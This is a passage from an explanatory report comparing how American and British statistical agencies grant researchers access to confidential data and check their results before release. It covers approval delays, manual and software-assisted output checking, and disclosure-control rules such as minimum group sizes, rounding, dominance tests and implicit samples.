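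NHS England approves each project, and in 2023 it accepted only work related to Covid-19. The Bennett Institute publishes a log of the programs that researchers run on patient records, and it publishes the programs themselves within a year. Outsiders can therefore examine what a researcher did with the records without access to them.

### The two countries compared

The table compares the usual routes to Census Bureau and ONS data.

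| | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| **Who approves** | Census Bureau, plus other agencies if the project uses their data | Data owners and the Research Accreditation Panel |
| **Where one sits** | Research data centre; elsewhere for some projects without tax data | Secure room or SafePod; office or home for some projects |
| **Sanctions** | Up to $250,000 and five years in prison; suspension or lifetime ban | Criminal prosecution for some disclosures; suspension or loss of accreditation |
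| **Cost** | Varies by centre and agency | ONS training is free, as is office or home access to its service |
| **Waiting time** | Up to 12 weeks for project review, then at least 3–4 months for security clearance | About 3–4 months for a well-prepared SecureLab application |

Much of the difference in waiting time comes from the order of the steps. The American economist can't submit her security paperwork until the Census Bureau has approved her project, whereas the Leeds researcher can train while others review his project. Even if the bureau approved her proposal in two months, she would probably wait five or six months in all. The British estimate is less certain than it looks, because it assumes that no data owner asks for changes.

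Starting the American background investigation earlier would save time for successful applicants. It would also mean investigating people whose projects the bureau later rejected.

### Delays and lost capacity in the United States

Researchers submitted 317 applications through the Standard Application Process in 2025, bringing the total since December 2022 to 1,191, not counting applications later withdrawn. These figures imply an average of about 437 a year in 2023 and 2024, so applications fell by roughly a quarter in 2025.

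NCSES reports that agencies took an average of 53 days in 2025 to review an application involving one agency, and 129 days for one involving several. Federal policy allows 84 and 168 days, respectively. Since the website opened, the averages have been 75 and 115 days, so in 2025 single-agency reviews were faster than average and multi-agency reviews were slower. Applications that also needed approval from a body outside the system, such as a state government, took 196 days on average.

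These averages cannot capture the experience of people who were unable to apply. Four agencies paused reviews, postponed their application period or withdrew data during 2025:

- The National Center for Education Statistics stopped reviewing applications in March because it lacked staff. It continued to check results from some existing projects.
- The tax authority's Statistics of Income Division postponed its annual application period, which normally falls in June. A hiring freeze prevented it from bringing in researchers whose projects it had already approved in 2024.
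- The Center for Behavioral Health Statistics and Quality paused new applications for its drug-use survey in June, also for lack of staff. It planned to resume in January 2026.
- The Bureau of Labor Statistics suspended access in July to everything except six datasets from its long-running surveys of young people. It cancelled most ongoing projects that used the suspended data.

The six datasets that the Bureau of Labor Statistics kept open account for about 80 percent of applications for its restricted data, so most prospective users were unaffected. The cancellations were more serious for people who had already applied and begun their research.

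Pierson, Bowen and colleagues (2026), in *2026 Midyear Update*, found that all 11 main US statistical agencies for which they had figures lost staff between the 2024 and 2026 fiscal years, with losses ranging from 14 to 88 percent. The Census Bureau's workforce fell by 19 percent, from 13,232 to 10,683, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics lost about a fifth of its staff. The National Center for Education Statistics fell from about 100 people to four in 2025, then rose to 12.

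The link between lost staff and lost access is clearest at the agencies that said they paused applications because of staffing or resources. It is harder to establish at the Census Bureau, which did not pause applications. NCSES's average review times combine all the agencies, and the bureau's staff numbers include many people who collect survey answers and do not work on research access.

Seven agencies, including the Census Bureau, were hiring again in 2026. Pierson and colleagues caution that hiring has barely begun to make up for the losses, and that new employees cannot immediately replace the experience of those who left. An agency may therefore reopen applications well before it can review proposals and support researchers as it used to.

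### British expansion and a change of systems

Britain has been adding places from which researchers can work. ONS's agreements for office and home access increased by 20 in one year, according to ADR UK's *Data access across the UK*. In July 2026 ONS counted 868 current projects in the Secure Research Service, including 254 started in the previous 12 months.

A newer platform, the Integrated Data Service, had been due to replace the Secure Research Service. In July 2025 ONS decided to keep the Secure Research Service running indefinitely, as ADR UK's *ONS shares an update on the future of the Secure Research Service* (2025) reported. It also stopped taking new applications from outside researchers for the Integrated Data Service, whose website had closed by October. Users of the older service no longer had to move, but people with projects planned or under way on the newer platform had to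 wait to learn what would happen to them.

The UK Data Service plans to replace SecureLab's secure environment with a cloud-based system over the next two to three years, according to *Vacancy* (Brown, 2026), an advertisement for a manager to lead the work. The new system is to include AI and automated workflows and connect with data held elsewhere in Britain and abroad. Applications for the manager's job closed on 11 November 2026, so it is too early to know whether the move will shorten the wait for access.

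## Who decides whether a result may leave, and how far can software help?

Researchers working in a data centre need separate permission to take results out. In the American centres, a Census Bureau official decides what may leave. In British facilities, two trained staff typically check each request. Practice elsewhere varies more. *Understanding output checking* (Green, Ritchie and Smith, 2020) found that Australia, France and Germany checked every result, while Denmark checked everything from inexperienced researchers and a random selection from the rest. The European Central Bank, Belgium and Sweden checked nothing and trusted researchers to follow the guidance. The bank's researchers had to accept permanent responsibility for any resulting harm, even if accidental.

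### An American request from start to finish

Suppose the economist studying factories finds that those that buy new machinery later hire more people. She wants to publish a regression, which estimates the effect of machinery while allowing for other differences between factories, such as size. She would follow the steps in the Federal Statistical Research Data Center's *Disclosure Avoidance Review Procedures* (2024).

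She first creates a folder inside the secure system. One part contains only the files she wants to take out, and the other contains the evidence that they are safe: a memo describing the request, counts of the firms behind each estimate, and every program she used to produce the results. The head of her project must agree to the request.

The counts have to describe the exact factories used in each calculation. The U.S. Census Bureau explains in *Disclosure Avoidance Methods* (2021) that statistical software often drops factories with missing answers, so two regressions that seem to cover the same factories may cover different ones. The economist would then need separate counts for each regression.

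The centre's administrator checks that the paperwork is complete and looks for risks in the results. If the economist edits a file during the review without being asked, the bureau treats it as a new request.

Once satisfied, the administrator sends the request to a disclosure avoidance officer at Census Bureau headquarters. The officer has delegated authority from the Disclosure Review Board and can approve most requests alone. Requests often have to go to the Board when they involve a very large number of estimates, small groups, areas that cover only part of a state, or unusual methods.

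The Board meets every Monday and takes requests until noon on the Wednesday before. The economist and the administrator write a summary of the problem and explain why she needs the results in their present form. Board members know statistics but may not know her field, so she has to explain its terms. If they understand what she wants to show, they can suggest a safer table that makes the same point.

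After approval, the bureau emails her the cleared files and an approval number. Her paper must include the number and a disclaimer that the views are hers and not the bureau's. The bureau has checked that the results protect confidentiality but has not checked them against its quality standards, so a cleared result can still be wrong.

The 2024 procedures told researchers to allow at least eight weeks after a request reached the officer, but the bureau's 2026 handbook advises six. Neither the administrator nor the officer will hurry a decision to meet a conference deadline.

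### Results the bureau refuses or discourages

Suppose the economist also notices that factories with new machinery pay less tax. The figures might all pass the confidentiality tests, but the bureau would still refuse to release them because they fall outside her approved topic. The bureau approved her access under census law for a particular study with particular benefits. If she could take out any safe figure, that approval would do little to limit how she used the data. The bureau also refuses to release large tables that her proposal did not describe.

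It strongly discourages requests for intermediate results, which the researcher does not expect to publish, because each release can restrict later ones. If the economist released an average for 400 factories and later one for 395 of them, readers could use the two to learn about the other five. Someone with enough published figures might even reconstruct some of the underlying records. Each project team therefore keeps a running count of its released estimates, and even unpublished preliminary tables count toward the limit on what the officer can approve alone.

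Researchers must also submit their programs for review, which usually takes about a week because programs may not contain any data. A line of code that selects incomes above 100,000 is generally acceptable, but one that selects incomes above 104,326 is not, because the number appears to come from the records. County codes can also reveal where a survey took place, which is often confidential. Written notes need the full review because their wording is less precise.

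### Releasing only the direction of an effect

The economist can get a result out in about a week if she leaves out its size. The U.S. Census Bureau calls this "sign and significance" output. It gives two versions of a regression that relates a firm's sales to its age and size:

| | Directions only | One estimate kept |
|---|---|---|
| Firm age | +\*\* | +\*\* |
| Firm size | +\* | 2.34 (0.567) |
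| Number of observations | 10,000 | 10,000 |

A plus sign means sales rise with age or size, and more stars mean stronger evidence that the pattern is not due to chance. In the second version, 2.34 is the estimated effect of size, and the number in brackets measures its uncertainty.

For the first version, a researcher typically has to supply only the number of firms in the sample, and the signs and stars generally do not count towards the project's total of released estimates. The second version contains an estimate, so the researcher has to supply the full set of supporting statistics.

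Researchers can also release sentences by the same route. A researcher may write that firm age is "positive and statistically significant when controlling for Firm Size", but "the effect is large" does not qualify because it indicates the amount. Comparisons can also reveal an amount. If a researcher publishes one group's average earnings and adds that another group's are not statistically different, readers can roughly infer the second average, so the bureau counts it as a released estimate.

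This helps a researcher who wants early comments or needs to show a journal that a finding holds under a different method. But it can leave out the size of an effect, which matters most to a policymaker. The economist could tell a conference that new machinery goes with more hiring, but not whether a typical factory took on one extra person or fifty.

### Fixed rules or principles?

American officers apply the Board's rules and refer difficult cases to it. Other facilities differ in how much freedom they give their output checkers.

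Under fixed rules, a result either passes or fails. For example, reviewers at UK LLC, a British service for data from long-running health and social studies, reject any output containing a count below ten, including zero, under its current guidance, *Statistical Disclosure Control (SDC)*. Researchers know in advance what will pass, every checker should reach the same answer, and staff need little statistical training. Software can also apply these rules.

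Principles-based checking starts with similar rules but treats them as rules of thumb. Alves and Ritchie's *Runners, repeaters, strangers and aliens* gives three conditions for an exception: the result must not be disclosive, it must matter to the research, and the researcher must rarely ask for exceptions. The second and third conditions stop researchers from arguing over every table. The checker can also refuse a result that meets the rule of thumb if it would still be disclosive.

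That second freedom matters because fixed rules can let disclosive results through. Alves and Ritchie imagine a rule that every figure must cover at least three people. A researcher reports that 90 percent of 20 men with diabetes lack a certain genetic marker. The figure covers 18 men, so it passes, but readers can work out that the other two have the marker. A facility could add a rule for each such case, but Alves and Ritchie cite a 17-word rule that grew to 47 words in an attempt to close every loophole, and then needed a specialist to interpret it.

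Fixed rules also block harmless results. Green and colleagues give the example of a table of qualifications by age, in which no one aged 16 or 17 has a university degree. Readers could have guessed that zero, but UK LLC's rule, as written, would block the table's release. A ban on zeros is also easy to evade. Checkers might block the statement that no one in a group went to college but miss the same fact when it is reported as 37 percent having left school without qualifications and 63 percent having only school qualifications.

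Alves and Ritchie mainly argue that a fixed rule must be strict enough to protect people and loose enough to let useful research out. If researchers can ask for exceptions, the facility can make its usual rule much stricter. They report that principles-based facilities commonly require each figure to be based on at least ten people.

Principles-based checking requires training for researchers as well as checkers, and its decisions are less certain because two checkers may disagree about the same table. The Bennett Institute, the group behind OpenSAFELY, acknowledges in *‘Safe Outputs’ and Statistical Disclosure Control in OpenSAFELY* that its principles-based reviews take longer than applying fixed rules would.

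Alves and Ritchie nevertheless believe the approach saves labour overall. ONS, which devised it, handled about 2,000 requests in 2010 with five checkers, each on duty one day a week. The checkers reported spending two to three hours of that day on the work, or roughly 15 to 25 minutes per request. Alves and Ritchie say this was cheaper than at comparable European facilities, but their evidence is conversations and presentations, and they acknowledge that a proper comparison would be difficult. They also note that the only peer-reviewed paper on the choice came from supporters of principles-based checking.

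Fixed rules can work where the questions are simple. Statistics Norway's online service, microdata.no, makes every decision by computer and tells users immediately. Its rules are very strict, with an initial minimum of 1,000 observations for a table, yet Alves and Ritchie report that users like it. LISSY, a service for international data on income and wealth, also checks programs automatically but can set some aside for a person to review. It handled 73,000 jobs in 2018 with a small staff.

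Alves and Ritchie are most critical of facilities that announce fixed rules and then bend them informally. Researchers cannot tell which requests will succeed, and any request might be an exception, so every checker needs the skills that fixed rules were supposed to make unnecessary. The American procedure avoids much of this confusion by sending exceptions to a named board with a written justification, though this adds delay.

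Principles-based checking is hardest to justify at a facility with few users. Green and colleagues describe a vicious circle in which a small facility gains little from investing in training, and then limits use because it fears the cost of checking. Neither principles-based nor rules-based checking offers much protection against a researcher who deliberately hides confidential values in a complicated result.

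### Sorting routine requests from unusual ones

Alves and Ritchie borrow their four categories from manufacturing, where managers sorted products by how predictable demand was. The percentages are their rough estimates.

| Type | Share of outputs | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runners | 80–90% | Small table with plenty of people behind each figure | Apply the standard rules |
| Repeaters | 10–20% | Graph, or table with a count below the usual minimum | Judge the result in context |
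| Strangers | 1–2% | Type of statistic the team has never seen | Have a specialist review it and write new guidance |
| Aliens | Not given | Individual records, quotations or video | Decide whether the facility should handle it at all |

The categories let a facility use its expensive staff where it needs them. Someone who can recognise common results and follow rules can clear the runners, while strangers need someone who knows enough statistics to see a new risk and has the tact to discuss it with the researcher. A type of output should be a stranger only once, because after a team has worked out how to treat its first heat map, for example, it can handle later ones as runners. It might decide that box plots, which show the spread of a set of values, always need a second look.

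Researchers do part of the sorting themselves. In British training, they learn that routine results clear faster and that they should discuss unusual ones before producing them. If the Leeds researcher wants a new kind of graph of pay gaps, he can ask about it before building his paper around it.

Some countries have used fees to encourage the same behaviour. Green and colleagues found that France allowed each user 20 free outputs, averaging 30 minutes of checking each, and charged for any more. The Netherlands charged by volume but released results free if staff could check them in under half an hour.

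### OpenSAFELY's checking service

OpenSAFELY, the platform for English health records, has published unusually detailed figures on its checkers' work. In 2023 its core team was a dozen people from the Bennett Institute, with others trained at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine and the University of Bristol. All were researchers who used the platform, according to the Bennett Institute's *The Opensafely Output Checking Service* (2023).

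The checkers take a course developed at the University of the West of England, which covers how to spot a risk and what to do when a researcher is unhappy about a refusal. To qualify, they must pass an assessment with sample requests and an essay question.

A researcher first looks at the results inside the secure system with a tool called Airlock, which automatically restricts very large files and certain file types (Bennett Institute, 2025). To take results out, the researcher describes each file on a form and lists any protection already applied, such as removing small counts. Two checkers then review the files independently and can approve a file, approve it subject to a change, or reject it. For example, they reject figures for individual doctors' practices because the platform does not permit their release in any form.

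Between July 2021 and October 2022, the OpenSAFELY output checking service received 447 requests, and the monthly number rose from fewer than 10 to more than 40. The typical request contained five files. The Bennett Institute's *Running the OpenSAFELY Output Checking Service* (2023) reports that checkers answered 91 percent of requests within seven days and 49 percent within two.

Checkers also timed 75 reviews in late 2022. About 55 percent took less than ten minutes and about 95 percent less than half an hour. Reviews lasting 30 to 40 minutes were rare but took up just over 30 percent of the checkers' time. This fits Alves and Ritchie's description of many easy requests and a few demanding ones.

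The timings also suggest that researchers spend most of the delay waiting for a checker to start. Even if both checkers spent half an hour on every request, 40 requests a month would take only 40 hours of work in total. By December 2024 the platform had 181 projects from 32 organisations, according to the Bennett Institute's *OpenSAFELY booklet 2024* (2024). The institute's *Output checking helps to keep private data safe* (2025) reports that the team has continued to check most requests in under seven days and that most checks take less than 30 minutes.

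OpenSAFELY's seven days and the Census Bureau's estimate of six to eight weeks measure different things. OpenSAFELY counts the time until it sends its first answer, even if that answer is that the researcher must change something and apply again. The Census Bureau's estimate covers the time until the researcher has the final files.

### How ACRO flags results

Much of output checking is looking for the same few problems, which software is well suited to do, but a finished table does not contain all the information the software needs. Green and colleagues concluded in 2020 that supplying this information for each table would take longer than having a person check it. They proposed running the checks as the researcher creates the table, while the software still has access to the underlying records.

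ACRO is a free software package that partly automates output checking. *A Multi-Language Toolkit for the Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs* (Preen, Albashir and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works with three popular statistical programming languages. Researchers add "acro" to the front of their usual command, and the software produces the table along with a second one that marks each figure "ok" or shows which test it failed.

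In one demonstration of ACRO, the researcher asks for the average grant in each of six years for four types of grant. Of the 24 averages, 17 pass. Six have too few contributors, and a seventh fails because its largest contributors account for too much of the total. The researcher can have ACRO blank out the failed figures, withdraw the table, or request an exception and give a reason. The reason in the demonstration is "Trust me, I'm a professor!" ACRO accepts any text as a reason, and a person has to decide whether it is good enough.

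The checker opens the results in a separate viewer, which OpenSAFELY developed. The viewer highlights problem figures in red, shows the researcher's reasons and records each decision. The checker can approve results the software flagged or reject results it passed. Each facility sets its own limits for the tests.

ACRO may be better than people at some checks. Checking whether one large firm dominates a total requires the individual values, which do not appear in the finished table. Green and colleagues say that researchers often ignore this check. However, people from secure facilities told the SACRO project, which developed ACRO further, that researchers know about the problem and deal with it during their analysis. If Green and colleagues are right, automation would ensure that a check researchers often skip gets done, at least for business data.

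A result that passes ACRO has met only a minimum set of tests. The software has limited support for graphs, and it sends unfamiliar types of output to a person without testing them. It also does not compare a new result with earlier ones, so it would miss the risk of releasing both of the economist's averages, for 400 and 395 factories, if each passed on its own.

Adding that comparison is hard because a disclosure might depend on the new result combined with several earlier ones. With 10,000 earlier results, software could compare the new one with each of them in 10,000 steps, but there are about 50 million pairs of earlier results and about 167 billion sets of three. Green and colleagues call the full problem unsolvable in theory because future results count as well. A facility therefore has to choose a manageable set to compare, such as the same researcher's recent results.

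### Should software replace one of the checkers?

The SACRO (Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs) project consulted facilities and members of the public on how much of the checking to automate. In its *Consensus Statement on the use of Automation when Checking the Disclosure Risk* (2023), supporters agreed that software should check results first and that people should still check them afterwards. The software gives a green light if it found no problem or has already fixed any it found, amber for a possible problem, and red for a definite one. A table showing a single Asian man who had suffered a heart attack would get a red light.

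The statement leaves each facility to decide whether every result still needs two checkers or whether one is enough. Much of the potential saving and much of the risk depend on that choice. A second person can catch what the first missed, but software with fixed tests will miss the same kinds of problem every time. Members of the public also worried that checkers might stop concentrating when they see a green light. The statement calls for extensive testing before adoption, and for facilities to monitor errors by both people and software.

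There is more evidence so far on whether ACRO can be installed than on whether it catches disclosures. OpenSAFELY and four Scottish facilities tried it and gave feedback during the project. Preen and colleagues list Public Health Scotland and the SAIL Databank in Wales among the organisations deploying it, but give no figures for time saved or disclosures missed.

Two newer projects are meant to provide such evidence. One, called SOAR, compares ACRO with manual checking in the Secure Research Service, according to DARE UK, a British programme that funds research infrastructure for sensitive data. The team got the Python version working there but had compatibility problems with the versions for the statistical languages Stata and R. Three outside organisations agreed to test the tools on real research.

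The other project, SOCRATES, is a pilot of semi-automated checking led by the UK Data Service. When the pilot began, the service's staff still checked every SecureLab result by hand. It was due to run from August 2025 to October 2026 and to test whether facilities could save time without weakening security.

ACRO uses fixed calculations, and the consensus statement stresses that semi-automated checking does not need AI. A language model might be able to read a finished table and the researcher's explanation of it, which was the obstacle Green and colleagues identified in 2020. Before letting either kind of software replace a checker, a facility would need to know how often the second checker catches a disclosure that the software and the first checker both missed.

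## What tests must a table, regression or graph pass before release?

A result generally passes if it is based on enough people or firms, is not dominated by one or two of them, and cannot be combined with other results to isolate a smaller group. British output checkers and American disclosure avoidance officers apply these tests to the group each number is based on, so a table with 30 numbers may need 30 sets of checks.

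The tests protect people's and firms' presence in the data, as well as details such as incomes and diagnoses. The Census Bureau's *FSRDC Disclosure Avoidance Review Procedures* (2024) forbids researchers to reveal whether a particular person or firm is included. *The SACRO guide to statistical output checking* (Ritchie, 2023) gives the example of a survey of swingers. Anyone who learns that a person took part knows that person is a swinger, whatever their answers were.

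### Minimum numbers of people or firms

The threshold rule sets a minimum number of people, households or firms behind each released figure. An average for one person is that person's value. An average for two is little better, because either person can use their own value to work out the other's. The U.S. Census Bureau also warns about small groups that appear in several overlapping tables. Someone could join the tables into a partial record of one person and match it to a public file.

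A minimum of three prevents this subtraction only if the people in the group keep their values private. In the six-row file, two vets who compared incomes could work out the third vet's income. Ritchie describes three as the only minimum with a clear statistical justification, but most organisations now use five or ten to leave a margin for error.

Small groups are also risky when there are few possible answers. If three employees rate their manager from 1 to 5 and the average is 4.67, the ratings must add up to 14, which is only possible with two fives and a four. Ritchie reports that many kinds of statistic can reveal exact values like this, though the risk falls rapidly as the group grows.

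The U.S. Census Bureau requires every figure to be based on at least three people, households or firms. For tax records, and for files that combine tax and census records, the tax authority sets higher minimums for smaller geographic areas.

| Area the figure describes | Minimum number of companies or homes |
|---|---|
| The country, or several states combined | 3 |
| One state | 10 |
| Part of a state | 20 |
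| One ZIP code | 100 |

The economist studying machinery would therefore need ten companies for an average covering Ohio and 100 for one covering a single ZIP code in Cleveland. She has to count companies rather than factories. An average for 12 factories owned by two companies would fail, because each company could use its own figures to work out the other's. Ritchie gives similar British examples, such as four doctors' surgeries under the same management and five census respondents from one family.

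UK LLC applies its minimum of ten to counts, averages, medians and standard deviations, and to percentages, which must describe at least ten people.

Unlike UK LLC, the U.S. Census Bureau allows counts of zero, because an empty group contains nobody to learn about. But in the workplace burnout survey, a count of zero people without symptoms would reveal that everyone in the group had symptoms.

American researchers also need special approval for results about a place with fewer people than the least populous state. Only about 4 percent of counties are large enough to avoid this, so a national map of county averages could show only about 100 of them without approval. In 2023 the Census Bureau expected most such results to need noise infusion. The Commerce Department's order of June 2026 bars that method in the bureau's statistical products. It leaves only suppression and coarsening, such as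 rounding or combining groups, according to APDU's *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products” (DAO 216-26)* (2026). In August the bureau was still writing guidelines for carrying out the order, according to its *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026).

### Hiding or combining small groups

If a table fails the threshold rule, the researcher can blank out the small counts, but readers may still be able to work them out. Ritchie illustrates this with a table of former students, using a threshold of ten.

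| | Men | Women | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| University | 212 | 104 | 316 |
| College | 21 | 8 | 29 |
| Vocational school | 18 | 4 | 22 |
| Total | 251 | 116 | 367 |

Hiding the 8 and the 4 doesn't protect them while the totals remain, because a reader can subtract 21 from 29 to get 8. The researcher could remove the affected totals or also hide the 21 and the 18. With all four numbers hidden, a reader can tell only that the number of college women is between 0 and 12, but the table loses two counts that were harmless in themselves. According to UK LLC, one of its most common reasons for rejecting a request is that readers could work out hidden counts.

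Combining the last two rows is usually better. The combined row, "College or vocational school", has 39 men and 12 women, so both counts pass and the totals can stay. The U.S. Census Bureau prefers this solution, and British training recommends trying it first. Ritchie says researchers who rethink their categories tend to use the new ones in every table, so there are fewer mismatched tables that someone could subtract from one another.

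### Rounding

Exact counts make subtraction easier, so American researchers must round the number of people or firms in a sample before publishing it.

| True count | Published as |
|---|---|
| Under 15 | "N < 15" |
| 15 to 99 | Nearest 10 |
| 100 to 999 | Nearest 50 |
| 1,000 to 9,999 | Nearest 100 |
| 10,000 to 99,999 | Nearest 500 |
| 100,000 to 999,999 | Nearest 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 or more | Four significant digits |

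The U.S. Census Bureau applies the four-digit rule to almost every other statistic, including averages, regression coefficients and standard errors, which must be rounded to four significant digits. Significant digits start at the first nonzero digit, so an average of 54,333 becomes 54,330 and a coefficient of 0.0123456 becomes 0.01235. This rounding rarely affects a study's conclusions.

Percentages need separate treatment because they can reveal the counts behind them. Ritchie considers a sample of 10,200 people, of whom 300 are Northern Irish. If the researcher reports them as 3 percent, a reader who knows the sample size would estimate 306. Reporting 2.94 percent gives an estimate of 299.88, so the reader can tell that the count is exactly 300.

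Researchers can protect a proportion in two ways. The U.S. Census Bureau works through both for a sample of 485 men and 710 women. One way is to round the counts to 500 and 700 before dividing:

700 ÷ (500 + 700) = 0.5833

The other is to divide the true counts and keep fewer digits:

710 ÷ (485 + 710) = 0.594

The second method allows three digits here because the sample has between 1,000 and 10,000 people. Smaller samples get one or two digits and larger ones get four. The second answer has fewer digits but is closer to the truth. The first answer is about one percentage point too low because rounding added 15 men and removed 10 women.

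The second method still relies on rounding the sample size. A reader who knew the sample had exactly 1,195 people could multiply by 0.594, get 709.8 and conclude there were 710 women. If the researcher reports the size as 1,200, the number of women could be anywhere from about 680 to 740.

### When one or two firms dominate

Concentration rules test whether a total could reveal the largest firm's sales, which can happen even when the total covers hundreds of firms. Rivals are the most likely to work out that figure, because they know their own sales and can subtract them from the total.

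Let X be the total, x₁ the largest firm's contribution, x₂ the second largest, and so on. Under the p% rule, a total passes if everyone outside the top two contributes at least p percent of what the largest firm does:

X − x₁ − x₂ ≥ (p ÷ 100) × x₁

Under the (n,k) rule, a total passes if the n largest firms together contribute no more than k percent of it:

x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ ≤ (k ÷ 100) × X

The U.S. Census Bureau sets n at 2 and keeps p and k secret. The table uses p = 10 and k = 90 for illustration, with total sales of 1,000 in each market.

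| Largest firm | Second firm | All others | p% rule | (n,k) rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 350 | 50 | Fails: 50 is less than 60 | Fails: 950 is more than 900 |
| 500 | 440 | 60 | Passes: 60 is more than 50 | Fails: 940 is more than 900 |
| 450 | 300 | 250 | Passes: 250 is more than 45 | Passes: 750 is less than 900 |

In the first market, the second firm can subtract its own 350 from 1,000 to learn that the largest firm sold at most 650, which is about 8 percent above the true figure of 600. In the second market, the same subtraction gives 560, which is 12 percent above the true figure of 500. The p% rule measures how closely a well-informed rival could estimate the largest firm's sales, while the (n,k) rule measures the largest firms' combined share of the market.

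With these settings the (n,k) rule is always at least as strict. Any total that passes it leaves at least 10 percent of all sales to the smaller firms, which must be at least 10 percent of the largest firm's sales. The bureau applies the (n,k) rule to data from before 1992 and the p% rule to later data. (The 2023 handbook also describes the p% rule in a sentence that has the test backwards. The formula is correct.)

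The second market also suggests why p is secret. A rival who knew that p was 10 could infer from the total's release that the smaller firms together sold at least a tenth as much as the leader. The 560 left after subtracting the rival's own sales must therefore be at least 1.1 times the leader's sales. This lowers the rival's upper limit for the leader's sales from 560 to 509, very close to the true 500.

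Dominance can also occur in research on workers. The U.S. Census Bureau describes a sample of 1,000 workers, 950 of them from one firm and the other 50 from 50 different firms. The sample is large, but its average pay is largely that one firm's pay. Researchers who use business records to study workers must therefore check how many workers come from each employer.

Ritchie doubts that dominance matters much in practice. It is a risk only when the largest values are many times larger than the rest and a rival knows both its own rank and roughly what the smaller firms sell. BP and Shell might dominate a British oil total, but they probably know more about each other's business than they could learn from it. He advises checkers not to spend much time on dominance unless the sector or area is small, the largest firms are easy to identify and each is as big as all the smaller ones combined. This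 is a reasonable way to direct a checker's attention, but it covers only what rivals could learn, and a journalist or a customer may know much less about BP than Shell does.

### Implicit samples

Two results can each pass every test and still reveal one person's income when someone compares them. Suppose a researcher publishes the average income of 40 people, $30,000, and later the average for 39 of them, $29,500. A reader who knows the sizes of the groups can multiply and subtract:

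40 × $30,000 = $1,200,000

39 × $29,500 = $1,150,500

Missing person's income = $49,500

When one released sample contains everyone in another plus one more person, readers can isolate that person by subtracting the smaller sample from the larger. A group that can be isolated this way is called an implicit sample.

Rounding does not solve this. Both counts become 40, but both averages already meet the four-digit rule and stay the same. Even if the researcher had rounded the averages to get those figures, the calculated income would be within $400 of the truth. Rounded counts alone might not reveal that one person had left, but researchers normally explain why a sample changed, and "we excluded one outlier" would be enough. Since both counts round to 40, the larger group must have between 36 and 44 people. The missing person's income works out at $47,500 for a group of 36 and $51,500 for a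 group of 44, so the reader still knows it fairly precisely.

Dropping an outlier is ordinary research practice, but it singles out the person with the most unusual value. In an example from Ritchie, average earnings in a village of 16 people are £49,125. A researcher leaves out the highest earner and reports an average of £32,400 for the remaining 15. Anyone with both averages can calculate that the missing villager earned £300,000.

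The U.S. Census Bureau therefore requires implicit samples to pass the same tests as any other sample. The implicit sample in the first example fails because it contains one person and the minimum is three. Researchers must give reviewers exact counts, even though they will publish rounded ones, so that reviewers can see such differences. Researchers must also look for implicit samples between a new request and earlier ones, and between their results and published statistics.

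Implicit samples multiply as a project continues. In one of the bureau's examples, a researcher releases results for 100 firms, for the 48 of them that have employees, and for the 30 that are large. Readers can deduce that 52 firms have no employees and 70 are small, but not how many of the large firms have employees. Once the researcher also releases results for the 27 large employers, readers can work out the rest of the table by subtraction.

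| | Large | Small | All sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| With employees | 27 | **21** | 48 |
| Without employees | **3** | **49** | 52 |
| All firms | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The last request exposed a group of three large firms without employees. Three firms just meet the minimum for a national figure from tax data, but are too few for a state figure. The researcher might have to give up the result for the 27 firms because of information that was already public.

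Changing a definition can have the same effect. If one regression counts people with "some college or higher" as educated and another counts only those with a degree, comparing the two regressions isolates the people who started college but did not graduate.

The bureau makes an exception when the two samples are used for different analyses. If a researcher publishes average pay for one group and a regression on hiring for the other, readers have no matching figures to subtract.

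Ritchie finds very little evidence on how often anyone could exploit implicit samples in real research. Researchers select and clean data in so many ways that two projects seldom produce samples that differ by exactly one person, so he expects the problem mainly within a single project. He also sees the problem as a reason to set minimums above three, because larger groups are less likely to differ by just one person. Even a minimum of ten would not have protected the person earning $49,500, since the groups of 40 and 39 would both pass.

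### Medians, maximums and graphs

A median or other percentile is often one person's exact value. American researchers usually have to replace it with the average of at least 11 values: the one at that position and five on either side. With 101 salaries, for example, the median is the 51st, and the researcher would report the average of the 46th to the 56th. If they report several percentiles, no value can count towards more than one of them, so reporting the median and both quartiles requires data on about 44 people. The U.S. Census Bureau usually allows a true percentile if at least 11 people share that value, as might happen with a median age of 33.

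Ritchie would release true percentiles and test the size of the groups on either side of them. In his example of 132 men and 80 women, the top tenth contains 13 men but eight women. With a minimum group size of ten, the men's percentile passes and the women's fails. The American rule hides an individual's exact salary, whereas Ritchie is more concerned that a percentile reveals a limit on the values of everyone on one side of it, and he thinks it is generally hard to tell who is at a particular position.

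A maximum can disclose information in two ways. The highest salary in a sample may belong to someone readers can identify, and it shows that nobody else in the sample earns more. The U.S. Census Bureau releases a maximum or minimum only if at least 11 people or firms share it. Ritchie would consider what people could learn from the value. A lowest wage equal to the legal minimum reveals nothing, while a highest salary of £120,000 might reveal something about teachers but not about senior lawyers. He does not expect rounding to help much, because an extreme value is still extreme after rounding.

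A scatterplot has one dot for each person or firm, so it is effectively a table of counts that are all one. The bureau generally does not allow scatterplots of individual observations. Ritchie is more permissive. He discusses a plot of age against hourly wage in 2002, in which one 19-year-old earns about £70 an hour. To identify this person, a reader would need other information, such as the name of the company that all the data came from. Ritchie finds no plausible way for someone to get that information and concludes that the plot is safe to release. An American researcher could not rely on this argument alone, because the bureau requires proof that a result meets its standards even when the practical risk is low.

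A graph's file format can also reveal the original values, because some formats store the exact position of every plotted point even when the picture looks rough. The bureau accepts only formats that store images as pixels, and it recommends releasing the numbers as a table and drawing the graph outside the research environment.

Density curves are smoothed versions of histograms, and the bureau prefers them because they do not show individual observations. They can still reveal an isolated value. In one of the bureau's examples, a small bump at 9, far from the rest of the curve, shows that a single person or firm has that value. Researchers therefore have to take several precautions:

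- They divide the horizontal axis into intervals and check that each contains at least three people or firms.
- They usually cut 5 percent from each end of the curve to remove extreme values.
- They put only broad, rounded numbers on the axes.
- They leave out the bandwidth, which is the setting that controls how much the software smooths the curve. A reader could subtract it from the highest value on the plot and get close to the true maximum.

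Ritchie puts density curves in the same low-risk group as regression coefficients, although he intended to develop his guidance on graphs further. The bureau's example is a good reason for caution because the bump was visible under two common smoothing methods.

### Regressions

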